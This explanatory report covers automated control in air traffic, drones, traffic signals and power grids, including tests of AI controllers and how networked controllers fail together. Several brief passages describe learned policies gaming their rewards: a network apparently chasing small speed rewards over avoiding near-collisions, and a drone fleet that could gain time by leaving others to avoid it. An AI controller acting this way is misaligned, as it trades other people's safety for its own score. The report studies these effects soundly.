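Airspace is divided into blocks called sectors. One air traffic controller, often with a colleague who plans ahead, is responsible for all the aircraft in a sector. Controllers in neighbouring sectors agree on where and at what altitude each aircraft will cross from one sector to the other.

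Computers predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but people still decide what to do, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. The closest system they found to an automated decision-maker was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that uses rules of thumb and was not yet in operation.

Researchers have tried to automate this job for more than 50 years. Carvell and colleagues blame the slow progress partly on tests too simplified to resemble the real task. They work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air navigation provider. They adapted their test from one that people already have to pass.

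New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course based on British regulations. They practise on about 30 simulated exercises in an invented sector called Medway, while someone plays the pilots. The researchers recreated these exercises in their digital twin, a simulation that mirrors real British airspace. Programs could practise on the training exercises, but the researchers kept the exam exercises hidden, as they are for human trainees.

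The exam covered four skills:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft apart, and making sure they will stay apart.
- **Controlling:** giving effective and timely instructions.
- **Planning:** anticipating conflicts and preparing for them.
- **Coordination:** delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

The researchers left out communication, because the programs send instructions as data instead of speaking on the radio. They also left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

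Each program controlled traffic in three runs of 30 minutes. An instructor watched each run, graded every skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the reports together and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate passes only if every skill is satisfactory.

Such grades are partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers also had at least seven instructors grade the same 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by programs. Their rankings agreed moderately, with an average correlation between instructors of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The instructors were about as consistent in grading programs as in grading people.

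The exam tested two programs, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and altitudes, which an optimisation algorithm adjusts in search of a safe and efficient plan.

| Program and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
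| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon passed coordination because its designers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit altitude. Its routes were efficient, but less orderly and repeatable than the techniques the college teaches. Hawk's instructions looked more familiar to the instructors, but in January three of its aircraft missed their exit altitudes. Its developers then changed the rules so it would detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft left at the right altitude.

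It seems Hawk was tested on the same three exercises both times, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other exercises. Neither program is a learned controller, so the grades are not evidence of how well a learned controller would do.

### Why both programs failed on safety

No aircraft came too close to another in Falcon's runs, and the assessor noted that Hawk had also maintained separation throughout. Both systems failed because they had not *ensured* separation. For Hawk, the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

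Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and wants to climb to 36,000. In four minutes it will cross the path of aircraft B, which is flying level at 33,000. If A climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will pass 3,000 feet above B. A program that relies on this prediction lets A climb. But if the pilot starts a minute late and the aircraft, heavy with fuel, climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, A will be at 33,000 feet, the same altitude as B, when their paths cross.

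A trained air traffic controller first clears A only to 32,000 feet, and lets it climb further once it has passed B. The aircraft then stay apart no matter how slowly A climbs, even if the radio fails before the next instruction. A burns a little more fuel this way.

The N-1 rule applies the same principle to power grids. In both cases, a good record over a few runs is weak evidence of safety because it may only mean that nothing unusual happened. Hawk and Falcon had no separation losses. But if a learned controller were rewarded on that count alone, leaving the margin that the assessor was looking for would improve its reward only if its training included enough slow climbs and pilots who responded late.

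### Collision avoidance on board

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the ground, in case the other layers fail. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, then divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until closest approach.

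When two aircraft at cruising altitude are too close in height, TCAS warns their pilots about 48 seconds before the aircraft would meet and tells them to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. Two jets flying head-on would still be more than 9 miles apart at 35 seconds, so their pilots would have to act before the jets came within the standard 5-mile separation.

TCAS first chooses a direction. Suppose jet A is flying level at 35,000 feet and jet B is 300 feet higher. TCAS assumes that A's pilots will take five seconds to react and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, which changes their altitude by about 700 feet before the jets pass. A would pass 1,000 feet below B if it descended, but only 400 feet above B if it climbed through B's altitude, so TCAS chooses down. It then picks the gentlest instruction that leaves enough room, which at this altitude means 600 feet. Staying level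 would leave only 300 feet, so TCAS tells the pilots to descend.

B's equipment makes the same calculation and would normally choose to climb. But because measurements differ slightly, two jets at nearly the same altitude might both choose to climb. To prevent this, as soon as one aircraft has chosen to pass above, it sends the other a message not to do the same, and the other must choose a compatible manoeuvre. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a number unique to each aircraft, reverses its choice. The tie-break is arbitrary, but it works because every aircraft with TCAS follows it. Pilots must follow TCAS even when an air traffic controller tells them otherwise, a rule that regulators made explicit after the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany.

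TCAS consists of hand-written rules that engineers have revised over decades, and changing one rule can have side effects elsewhere. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead specify how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the best response to each situation in advance. The situation, s, includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time left, and any instruction the pilots have already received. For each possible instruction a, the computer calculates

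cost(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min cost(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the situation a second later will be s′, and the last term is the cost of the best instruction available then. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft meet, when a near-collision has a very high cost, and works backwards one second at a time, storing the results in a large table.

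In an invented example, a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an instruction to climb carries 5, because needless alarms disturb pilots and traffic. With 40 seconds left, the expected penalty for waiting might be 2, since most such encounters resolve themselves and there will still be time to climb later. The penalty for climbing now would be slightly over 5, so ACAS X waits. With 25 seconds left and the aircraft still converging, the expected penalty might be 30 for waiting and 6 for climbing, so it issues an instruction to climb. In flight, the equipment has to look up only a few table entries. Because its measurements are uncertain, it averages the penalties over the situations the aircraft might be in and picks the instruction with the lowest average.

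ACAS X uses a table that is computed from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and doesn't change in flight, so it is not a learned controller. Like a learned controller, though, it may not give the best advice if pilots respond differently from those in the model.

### Learning to keep many aircraft apart

TCAS and ACAS X handle only the last seconds before a possible collision. Some researchers are training AI controllers to keep whole streams of aircraft apart over minutes, without a human air traffic controller. They use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many aircraft learn in the same simulation and the best action for each depends on what the others do. The aircraft learn a policy, which maps what an aircraft observes to an action. They often share one policy and learn from their pooled experience.

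Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained such a policy for air taxis that can hover. Every second, each aircraft may speed up or slow down by 5 knots or hold its speed, but it cannot turn or change altitude. It earns a reward for flying near its desired speed when no conflict is in sight, and a penalty that grows as it gets closer to another aircraft. The penalty is 100 if the two come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near-collision.

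Aziz and Wei trained the policies on about 75 days of simulated traffic, always on two routes crossing at a random angle. They then tested the policies in airspace not used in training. The table compares their best design with an older one. The minutes in the table are totals over all pairs of aircraft in an average run.

| Airspace | Near-collisions per run, new design | Near-collisions per run, older design | Minutes within 5 miles, new design | Minutes within 5 miles, older design |
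|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes merging | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Merging routes, then a crossing | 0.000 | 0.010 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Random routes | 0.003 | 0.012 | 26 | 25 |

On fixed routes the policy transfers well. On random routes there are still almost no near-collisions, but pairs of aircraft spend a total of 26 minutes closer than the standard allows. A human trainee with these results would fail the NATS exam. The test also understates the time spent too close, because the simulation could remove an aircraft that had lost separation if that aircraft was able to slow to a stop.

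The 5-mile standard is for jets, so it may be too strict a test of this policy. Two air taxis approaching each other at 120 knots each would take 75 seconds to cover that distance, not 19. Aziz and Wei also suspect that speed changes alone aren't enough on random routes, which seems likely, since an air traffic controller would send one aircraft higher. But the simulation also made the task easier by giving every aircraft perfect data about the others.

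The largest of three versions of the neural network kept closest to the desired speeds but had the most near-collisions, an average of 0.037 per run. Aziz and Wei suggest that it may have learned to collect the frequent small rewards for speed rather than avoid the rare large penalties, though they also say it may just have needed more training.

### Drone traffic management

Delivery drones are too numerous and fly too low for air traffic controllers to direct individually. Drone traffic management uses software from several companies instead of human controllers, and is the closest thing in aviation to a network of automated controllers.

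Before a flight, the drone company's software shares where the drone will be and when. Other companies' software checks this against their own plans, and if two plans overlap, one of them has to change. This is called strategic deconfliction. During the flight, the software monitors whether the drone is keeping to its plan. If two drones get too close, they have to adjust their speed or course immediately, which is called tactical deconfliction.

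Planning ahead is safer but uses more airspace. Suppose a drone needs 400 seconds for a 10-kilometre route. If it reserves the whole route for the whole flight, nine drones an hour can use it. If it reserves each kilometre for only a minute, the route can take up to 60 an hour, but a drone delayed half a minute by wind may run into the next one's reservation. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the delivery company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagree about how much to plan in advance and how much to settle in flight.

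Drone rules are still catching up with the technology. In the United States, a planned FAA rule called Part 108 would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The final version was still under federal review on December 3, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to open up deliveries, inspections and emergency response if the government gets the safety architecture right. NASA is extending its drone traffic framework to air taxis, emergency response and federal security, according to AirPro News' *NASA UTM Architecture Targets Drones and Advanced Air Mobility* (2026). The European Union has had rules for shared drone airspace, which it calls U-space, since 2023.

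### When two fleets use different policies

Companies are unlikely to share the software that steers their drones. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when two fleets with separately trained policies meet. In its simulation, two companies each fly 10 delivery drones over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. The drones fly four routes of about 10 kilometres, which merge at two points and cross at one. They can change only their speed. Each drone receives the position and speed of the drones ahead of it, which the FAA requires drones to broadcast.

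Each fleet trains its own policy and keeps it private. A drone loses 1 point if it comes within 100 metres of another drone, and both are removed from the simulation. It loses up to 0.1 points for being between 100 and 500 metres away, depending on the distance. It gains 0.1 points for each completed delivery, so the 1-point penalty cancels out ten deliveries.

In the table, "fast" drones have a top speed of 45 metres per second and detect others within 1,000 metres. "Slow" drones reach 30 metres per second and detect others within 750 metres. The rule-based policy is an improved version of a conventional method.

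| Fleet A | Fleet B | Near-collisions per run | Deliveries completed, of 20 | Minutes per flight, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, fast | Rules, slow | 0.77 | 18.5 | 5.9 / 7.1 |
| Learned, fast | Learned, slow | 0.22 | 19.6 | 7.2 / 8.9 |
| Learned, fast | Rules, slow | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Rules, fast | Rules, fast | 0.53 | 19.4 | 5.1 / 5.1 |
| Learned, fast | Learned, fast | 0.30 | 19.8 | 7.4 / 7.5 |
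| Learned, fast | Rules, fast | 0.14 | 19.9 | 5.5 / 5.0 |

Two fleets using learned policies had fewer near-collisions than two rule-based fleets, but the safest combination was one of each. This is probably because the rules stay the same throughout training, so the learning fleet can adapt to them, while two learning fleets each have to adapt to another fleet that keeps changing. When a fast and a slow fleet both used learned policies, about three-quarters of the remaining near-collisions were between drones of different companies, compared with a third when the same drones followed rules.

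When a fast fleet and a slow fleet both used learned controllers, they had a near-collision about once every 90 flights. The best combination had one about every 3,300 flights. These rates would be far too high for a real service, although the researchers deliberately made the traffic unusually dense.

Sharifi and colleagues describe pairs of learned fleets as more efficient than mixed pairs because they earned higher rewards, but the learned pairs' flights took longer. The reward also favours steady speeds, which may explain the difference. Customers waiting for parcels would probably care more about flight time, and by that measure the mixed pairs were more efficient.

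The researchers also conclude that the outcome is biased against the company with weaker drones, whose flights took 24% longer when both fleets used learned policies. This evidence is unconvincing, because the slow drones would need 49% longer even in an empty sky if both fleets flew at top speed. In the more informative comparison, between equally fast drones, the learned fleet took 9% longer than the rule-based one, which suggests that it gave way more often. If so, a company could gain time by making its drones less cautious and letting its competitors' drones avoid them.

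Every pair of policies in the experiment had also trained together. In a real city, a company could update its software overnight, leaving the other fleets to operate alongside a policy they had never trained with. TCAS avoids this problem because every aircraft follows the same published rules about which one climbs and which descends, regardless of who made the equipment. The fleets in the experiment had no shared rules and relied on behavior they had learned by training against each other.

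## City traffic: signals, routing and vehicle fleets

Traffic signals determine when vehicles may cross a junction, while drivers, navigation apps and fleet companies choose the routes. A city authority controls only the signals. If it speeds up traffic on one street, more drivers may choose that street, and the traffic will then differ from what the authority planned for.

### Phases, cycles and offsets

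A phase is a set of movements that can have a green light together, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight. A cycle is one full round of phases, and the split is the share of green time that each phase gets. The offset is the time between the start of the cycle at one junction and its start at the next.

A lane lets through about 1,800 cars an hour while its light is green. With 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, it can pass 600 an hour. Each change of phase wastes about four seconds while one stream of traffic stops and another starts. Four phases waste 16 seconds per cycle, which is 27% of a 60-second cycle but 13% of a 120-second one. Longer cycles let more cars through but make people wait longer at red.

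Offsets create "green waves". If two junctions are 400 metres apart and cars drive at 50 kilometres an hour, the second light should turn green 29 seconds after the first. For cars going the other way, the first light should turn green 29 seconds after the second. A 58-second cycle allows both, but a 90-second cycle forces engineers to favour one direction.

Engineers choose all these numbers in advance for a fixed-time signal. An actuated signal uses detectors to extend a green light while cars keep arriving. Adaptive systems adjust the timings of many junctions together. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic says that only 4 to 5% of American signals are adaptive. The most common adaptive systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction.

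Britain's Transport Research Laboratory developed SCOOT, one of the best-known adaptive signal systems, around 1980. Detectors well before the stop line count approaching cars, and a computer predicts the queues. According to PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control*, the computer adjusts cycles, splits and offsets to minimise a score, typically the sum of average queue length and number of stops. The original report, *SCOOT*, describes these adjustments as "in frequent, small increments", which suit a system with delays. SCATS, developed in Sydney, has its detectors at the stop line instead and measures how fully cars use each green. Long gaps between crossing cars indicate that the phase has time to spare.

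Both systems collect data from across the network and send new timings back to the junctions. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the load on such a system grows with the network and a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control needs no central computer and no forecast. Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides invented the method in 1992 to route data through radio networks. Pravin Varaiya and others adapted it to traffic signals about 20 years later.

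One way to measure congestion is to square the length of every queue and add up the squares, so that one long queue counts for more than several short ones. When a car leaves a queue of x cars and joins a queue of y cars on the next road, the total changes by

(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2

The total therefore falls fastest if the junction moves cars from long queues to short ones. If drivers leave the next road in several directions, y becomes an average of the queues there. For a movement from road l to road m, this gives the weight

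w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) · x(m, p)

Here x(l, m) is the number of cars on road l waiting to enter road m, and r(m, p) is the share of cars on m that continue to road p. The controller multiplies each weight by the movement's discharge rate, the number of cars per second that can cross at green. It adds up the results for each phase to get the phase's pressure, then gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

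Suppose one movement has 20 cars upstream and 15 downstream, and a conflicting movement has 12 upstream and 2 downstream. The differences are 5 and 10. If the discharge rates are equal, the second movement gets the green, even though its queue is shorter, because fewer cars are downstream. The first would get the green only if its discharge rate were more than twice as high, for example if it had three lanes instead of one.

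Varaiya proved that if any signal plan can keep up with the demand on a network, max-pressure control can too. "Keeping up" means that the average number of waiting cars stays below some fixed limit over the long run. The proof shows that the expected change in the sum of squares at each step is at most

k − ε · (total queue)

where k and ε are positive constants. Once the queues are long enough, the sum tends to shrink, and the average total queue can't exceed k/ε. This limit can be very large when demand is close to capacity, so the theorem promises that queues won't grow forever, not that they will be short.

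The theorem also assumes that every road can hold an unlimited number of cars. The 15 cars downstream in the example would fill a single lane about 100 metres long, and any more would back up into the junction. Some later versions of the method measure each queue as a fraction of the road's capacity, so that a movement into a full road gets a weight of zero or less. The theorem further assumes that each turn has its own queue, that cars reach the next queue immediately, and that the share of drivers making each turn stays the same on average.

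A single car on a quiet side street has a weight of only 1, so it could wait a long time when the main road is busy. Engineers can limit the wait by setting a maximum or by keeping the phases in a fixed order with a minimum green for each, but this reduces efficiency somewhat. A city does not have to convert every junction. In a simulation of 33 junctions that Al Asif and colleagues review, a version based on delays cut total travel time by 8.2% when it ran at every junction and by 10.4% when it ran at only eight well-chosen ones.

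### Signals that learn

Researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signals as well as aircraft, with one controller at each junction. PressLight (2019) rewards each controller for keeping pressure low. CoLight, from the same year, learns how much weight a junction should give to data from each of its neighbours. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) presents both as ways for junctions to adapt to traffic up and down the road. Varaiya's guarantee doesn't cover PressLight, because its learned policy can choose a phase other than the one with the highest pressure.

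*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) describes a grid of nine junctions in which each controller receives 79 numbers. Sixty-four describe nearby traffic. The other 15 give the current phase, the time since the last change and whether the lights are between greens, for the junction itself and its four neighbours. The controller then picks one of eight phases. All nine junctions share one policy, and the training reward is the sum of their scores, which depend on the vehicles on each junction's incoming roads. With a shared reward, a controller gains nothing by pushing its junction's queue onto a neighbour, but the learning algorithm has more difficulty working out which junction's action helped.

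Signal controllers can train with more information than they will have on the street. In *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the controllers train with a central view of traffic but afterwards observe only their own junction and its neighbours. During training, the researchers also vary the share of drivers who turn, so the controllers have to react to current traffic instead of memorising a pattern.

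In simulations, learned signal controllers reduce delay substantially, but the size of the reduction depends on what they are compared with. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the learned controller had an average delay of 27 seconds per vehicle, 46% less than with fixed timings and 34% less than with an actuated signal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a tougher comparison, an optimised actuated signal at a single junction, and finds 11% to 31% less delay, depending on the traffic movement. A controller trained on one traffic pattern did worse when the pattern changed substantially.

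In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied such changes systematically. They trained controllers on ten simulated networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China, then moved them to altered simulations that stood in for the real world. Every kind of change made the controllers perform worse. The most harmful was a delay of 20 to 60 seconds between a command and the change of lights. Training with the delay helped only a little, but predicting the traffic at the time the command would take effect removed most of the loss.

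No remedy for noisy or broken sensors, different driving conditions or different goals worked on every network. When sensors failed, even the best remedy sometimes made performance worse. Because the "real" streets were also simulated, a city can't use these tests to predict how much performance it would lose.

### The conflict monitor

Adaptive and learned controllers usually leave switching the lamps to another system. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes Surtrac, an adaptive system in Pittsburgh that requests phases from an ordinary signal controller in a cabinet at the junction. That controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times and safe transitions. Some researchers divide the work the same way in simulation. In *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), the program picks a phase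 every five seconds and the simulator handles the safety timings.

The cabinet also contains a conflict monitor, a separate device that reads the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a list of movements that may have green together. If two conflicting movements stay green together, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the lights flash. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* requires flashing red in every direction, which drivers treat as a stop sign.

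The monitor checks the wires and not the software, so it works whatever the software has commanded. It can also catch faulty switches and wiring mistakes, which the patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor* lists among the causes of improper signals. But it has no information about traffic, so a program that gave every green to the emptiest street would cause long queues without triggering it.

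### Gains on real streets

Results from real streets vary widely, and few come from anyone independent.

| System and place | Junctions | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surtrac, Pittsburgh | 9 | Travel time down 26% | Its developers |
| Max-pressure, Jerusalem | 1 | Travel time down 4% | Its developers |
| Green Light, Boston | 114 | "Traffic" down 13.5% | City's figure; Google monitors the effects |
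| AI signals in Haidian, Beijing | 13 | Speed up 21% | Not stated |
| AI signals in Chaoyang, Beijing | 62 | Delay at main junctions down over 15% | Not stated |
| AI signals, Shanghai | Over 1,200 | Speed up 4.1% | Not stated |

Surtrac is an optimiser, not a learned controller. At each junction it groups approaching cars into clusters, looks for the order of letting them through that causes the least delay, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the cars it will release. It can revise this plan every second. Smith and colleagues drove 12 routes through a nine-junction area 13 times under the old signals in March 2012 and 13 times under Surtrac in June. The sample was small, and one junction had previously run on a single uncoordinated plan, which was easy to improve on. At midday 11 of the 12 routes improved, but in the rush hours and the evening only eight did. On a later corridor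 of 23 junctions, cars stopped less often. Speeds rose in some directions but fell in at least one.

The pilot also measured only vehicles. According to Mobility Lab, pedestrians complained early on that they were stuck waiting at signals optimised for cars. A city that judges signals only by drivers' travel time would miss these delays.

Google's Green Light estimates traffic from Google Maps data and suggests new signal timings, which city engineers can enter in as little as five minutes, according to Google (2025). The changes are often small. In Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025), a Boston official describes adding seven seconds of green at one light and three at another. The official also gave the 13.5% figure, which presumably refers to congestion and not to the number of cars. The City of Boston announced up to 33% fewer unnecessary stops at certain junctions, which is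 a best-case figure and not an average.

According to Google Research's *Green Light*, Google's software also tracks the results after each change, so the company that recommends the timings also evaluates them. Vancouver began its own pilot in July 2026. The pilot will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. That leaves time for someone other than Google to measure the effect, and switching between old and new timings on randomly chosen days would be an inexpensive way to do it.

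Shanghai's system is by far the largest in the table. Xinhua reports that speeds rose by 14.3% on 15 selected roads and 12% in five selected areas, compared with 4.1% across all the junctions. Cities tend to start with their worst spots, where there is more to gain. Some of those spots would probably have improved anyway, because an unusually bad period is often followed by a more normal one. A 4.1% rise in speed shortens a 30-minute drive by a little over a minute, which is still valuable across a whole city.

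Traffic jams can have causes other than signals. In Shanghai's Yangpu district, for example, the AI system traced queues near a hospital to its full car park. The police retimed 20 nearby junctions, and average speed rose by 13.2% even though traffic grew by 14.9%, according to data from navigation services. The newer version of the system can also suggest changes to the lanes.

### When the fastest route slows everyone down

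A navigation app usually looks for the fastest route for each driver. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that when all drivers choose their own fastest route, adding a road can make every journey take more time.

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from one side of a city to the other. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road takes T/100 minutes if T drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes

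2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

The city then opens a very short link between the two routes, so that drivers can use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try it needs only about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads slow down, but switching still pays until all 4,000 drivers use both. Each journey then takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

No driver can save time by going back to their old route, because a wide road takes 45 minutes and a crowded narrow one takes 40. Everyone's journey now takes 15 minutes longer than before the link opened. The effect depends on how busy the roads are. With 1,000 drivers, the same link would cut the journey from 50 minutes to 20.

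A central planner could do slightly better than closing the link. If only 500 of the 4,000 drivers used it, their trips would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 drivers' trips would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. But an app that tried this would have to send seven out of eight users on a route 22.5 minutes slower than one they could see on the map. Many would ignore its directions or switch to another app.

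Drivers who know the roads well can cause the same problem without an app, but apps make it more likely by showing shortcuts to people who would never have found them. Apps also make it less likely that the share of drivers making each turn stays fixed, as Varaiya's theorem assumes. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Smith and Mounce of a small network with two signals and four routes, where drivers switch to faster routes. Accounting for downstream queues, which is the central idea of max-pressure control, increased delays at one junction and didn't reduce them at the other. The result may not hold on other networks, but it shows that a signal rule that seems to work well can perform worse once drivers change their routes in response.

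Cities could also coordinate signals and routes. The Beijing News suggests linking Chaoyang's traffic lights to navigation systems, which could keep drivers from all reaching a bottleneck at once.

### Driverless fleets

A driverless taxi steers and brakes using onboard software, while a central system assigns it passengers and places to wait. Cars in one fleet usually run the same software, so they may all react to an unusual situation in the same way. For example, many of Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

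Connected cars, with or without a driver, can also report their position and speed to the signals, which saves the city the cost of detectors. But a controller that relies only on these reports can't detect other cars. If a crowded street has few connected cars for a long time, its queue may keep growing because the controller gives it too little green time.

Unlike an individual driver, a fleet company can accept a slower trip for one car to speed up others. Suppose a company owns 1,000 of the 4,000 cars in Braess's example. It does best if it keeps 500 of them off the link and splits those evenly between the two original routes. Those 500 cars then take 82.5 minutes and its other 500 take 75, so the fleet's average falls from 80 minutes to 78.75. The 3,000 other drivers also take only 75 minutes, without changing their routes. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the fleet, so the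 company has little reason to slow down some of its own passengers.

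## How controllers that each work correctly can fail together

Controllers that each pass their own tests can still fail together in three ways. Several controllers can respond to the same error and together overcorrect it. Many controllers with similar settings can react to one event at the same moment. Two controllers can give contradictory commands that would each be safe alone but are dangerous together.

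Networks of conventional equipment have failed in all these ways. Learned controllers can fail in these ways too, and training adds some other problems.

### Overcorrection

Suppose N controllers measure the same error, e, and each corrects a fraction k of it at the same time. Together they subtract Nk times the error, so after each step

e(n+1) = (1 − Nk) · e(n)

The error shrinks only if Nk is below 2. The table starts with an error of 10 and uses k = 0.25.

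| Controllers | 1 − Nk | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.75 | −7.5 | 5.6 | −4.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.8 | 50.6 |

One controller removes the error slowly, and four remove it in a single step. Seven overshoot at every step, but the error still shrinks. With ten, the error grows by half at every step, even though each controller does exactly what the single one did. An engineer who tested one, two and then four controllers would see the results improve each time and have no warning that the error would grow with ten.

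Delay lowers the limit. If every controller acts on a measurement that is d steps old, the error dies away only if

Nk < 2 · cos(πd / (2d + 1))

| Delay (steps) | Nk must be below | Most controllers possible with k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0 |

The three-step limit also applied to the bather in the shower. With seven controllers, one step of delay is enough to start the swings.

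One remedy is to give each controller a smaller share of the correction, as droop does for power plants. Setting the shares requires knowing how many controllers there are, which is hard if customers connect new batteries and car chargers every week. Another remedy is to have the controllers act in turn, each taking a fresh measurement after the previous one has acted. If ten controllers each correct a quarter of the error they measure (k = 0.25), about 6% of the original error (0.75^10) remains after one round. Taking turns helps only if each action shows up in the measurements before the next controller acts.

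Random timing needs no coordinator. If each of the ten controllers has a one-in-five chance of acting at any step, two act on average, and the average error halves. About once in 240,000 steps, nine or more act together and increase the error.

Programs that trade with each other can get into similar loops. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. It also discusses the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading algorithms made the crash worse but did not start it. A temporary halt in trading helped to stop it, and the paper suggests that regulators could require similar pauses for interacting AI systems.

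Customers keep using electricity, so a power grid cannot pause, and neither can an aircraft in flight. The closest equivalent is a fallback, in which the controllers stop reacting to each other and return to a simple fixed rule when the swings pass a set limit.

### Simultaneous response: Virginia, July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit, apparently because a badly tightened connection had overheated. The line belongs to the power company Dominion, and PJM runs the high-voltage grid in that part of the eastern United States. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the two companies' preliminary findings.

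Protection systems cleared the short circuit in two to three cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second. They then tried to put the line back into service, which is standard practice because many short circuits, such as those caused by lightning, disappear by themselves. This one persisted, so each attempt caused another short circuit and voltage dip.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
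| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | The breaker at each end reconnects and disconnects |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW move to backup power |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each breaker makes a last attempt and locks open |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW move to backup power |

The later group of data centres disconnected for a different reason. Losing so much load at once had raised the voltage, and according to PJM the high voltage caused them to disconnect. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators took further steps to bring the voltage down.

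PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. The two groups add up to slightly more than that. PJM's load data also show nearly the whole drop by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second group, so the split between the two is uncertain.

The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, and PJM's area control error reached 3,928 MW. Operators ordered power plants to produce less and brought the control error back within its limit in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. The data centres reconnected within half an hour, and no other customers lost power as a result of the transfer, as far as the findings show. No relay misoperated and no breaker stuck. The equipment inside the data centres also did what its owners wanted and kept the servers running.

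This equipment consisted of conventional battery systems, switches and relays with fixed settings. No learned controller triggered the disconnection, so the event does not show whether learned controllers would have reacted better or worse. It does show how many devices with similar settings can affect the grid when they react together, whether people or software chose those settings.

The N-1 rule offers little protection here, because no single data centre draws 3,800 MW. Planners who treat each site as a separate load will miss the possibility that dozens disconnect at once.

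### Two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated

A smaller event in the same region in July 2024 shows in more detail how correct settings can conflict. A failed lightning arrester caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds, as the breakers kept trying to restore a line. About 1,500 MW of load disappeared, and NERC's *Incident Review* found that all of it was data-centre-type load.

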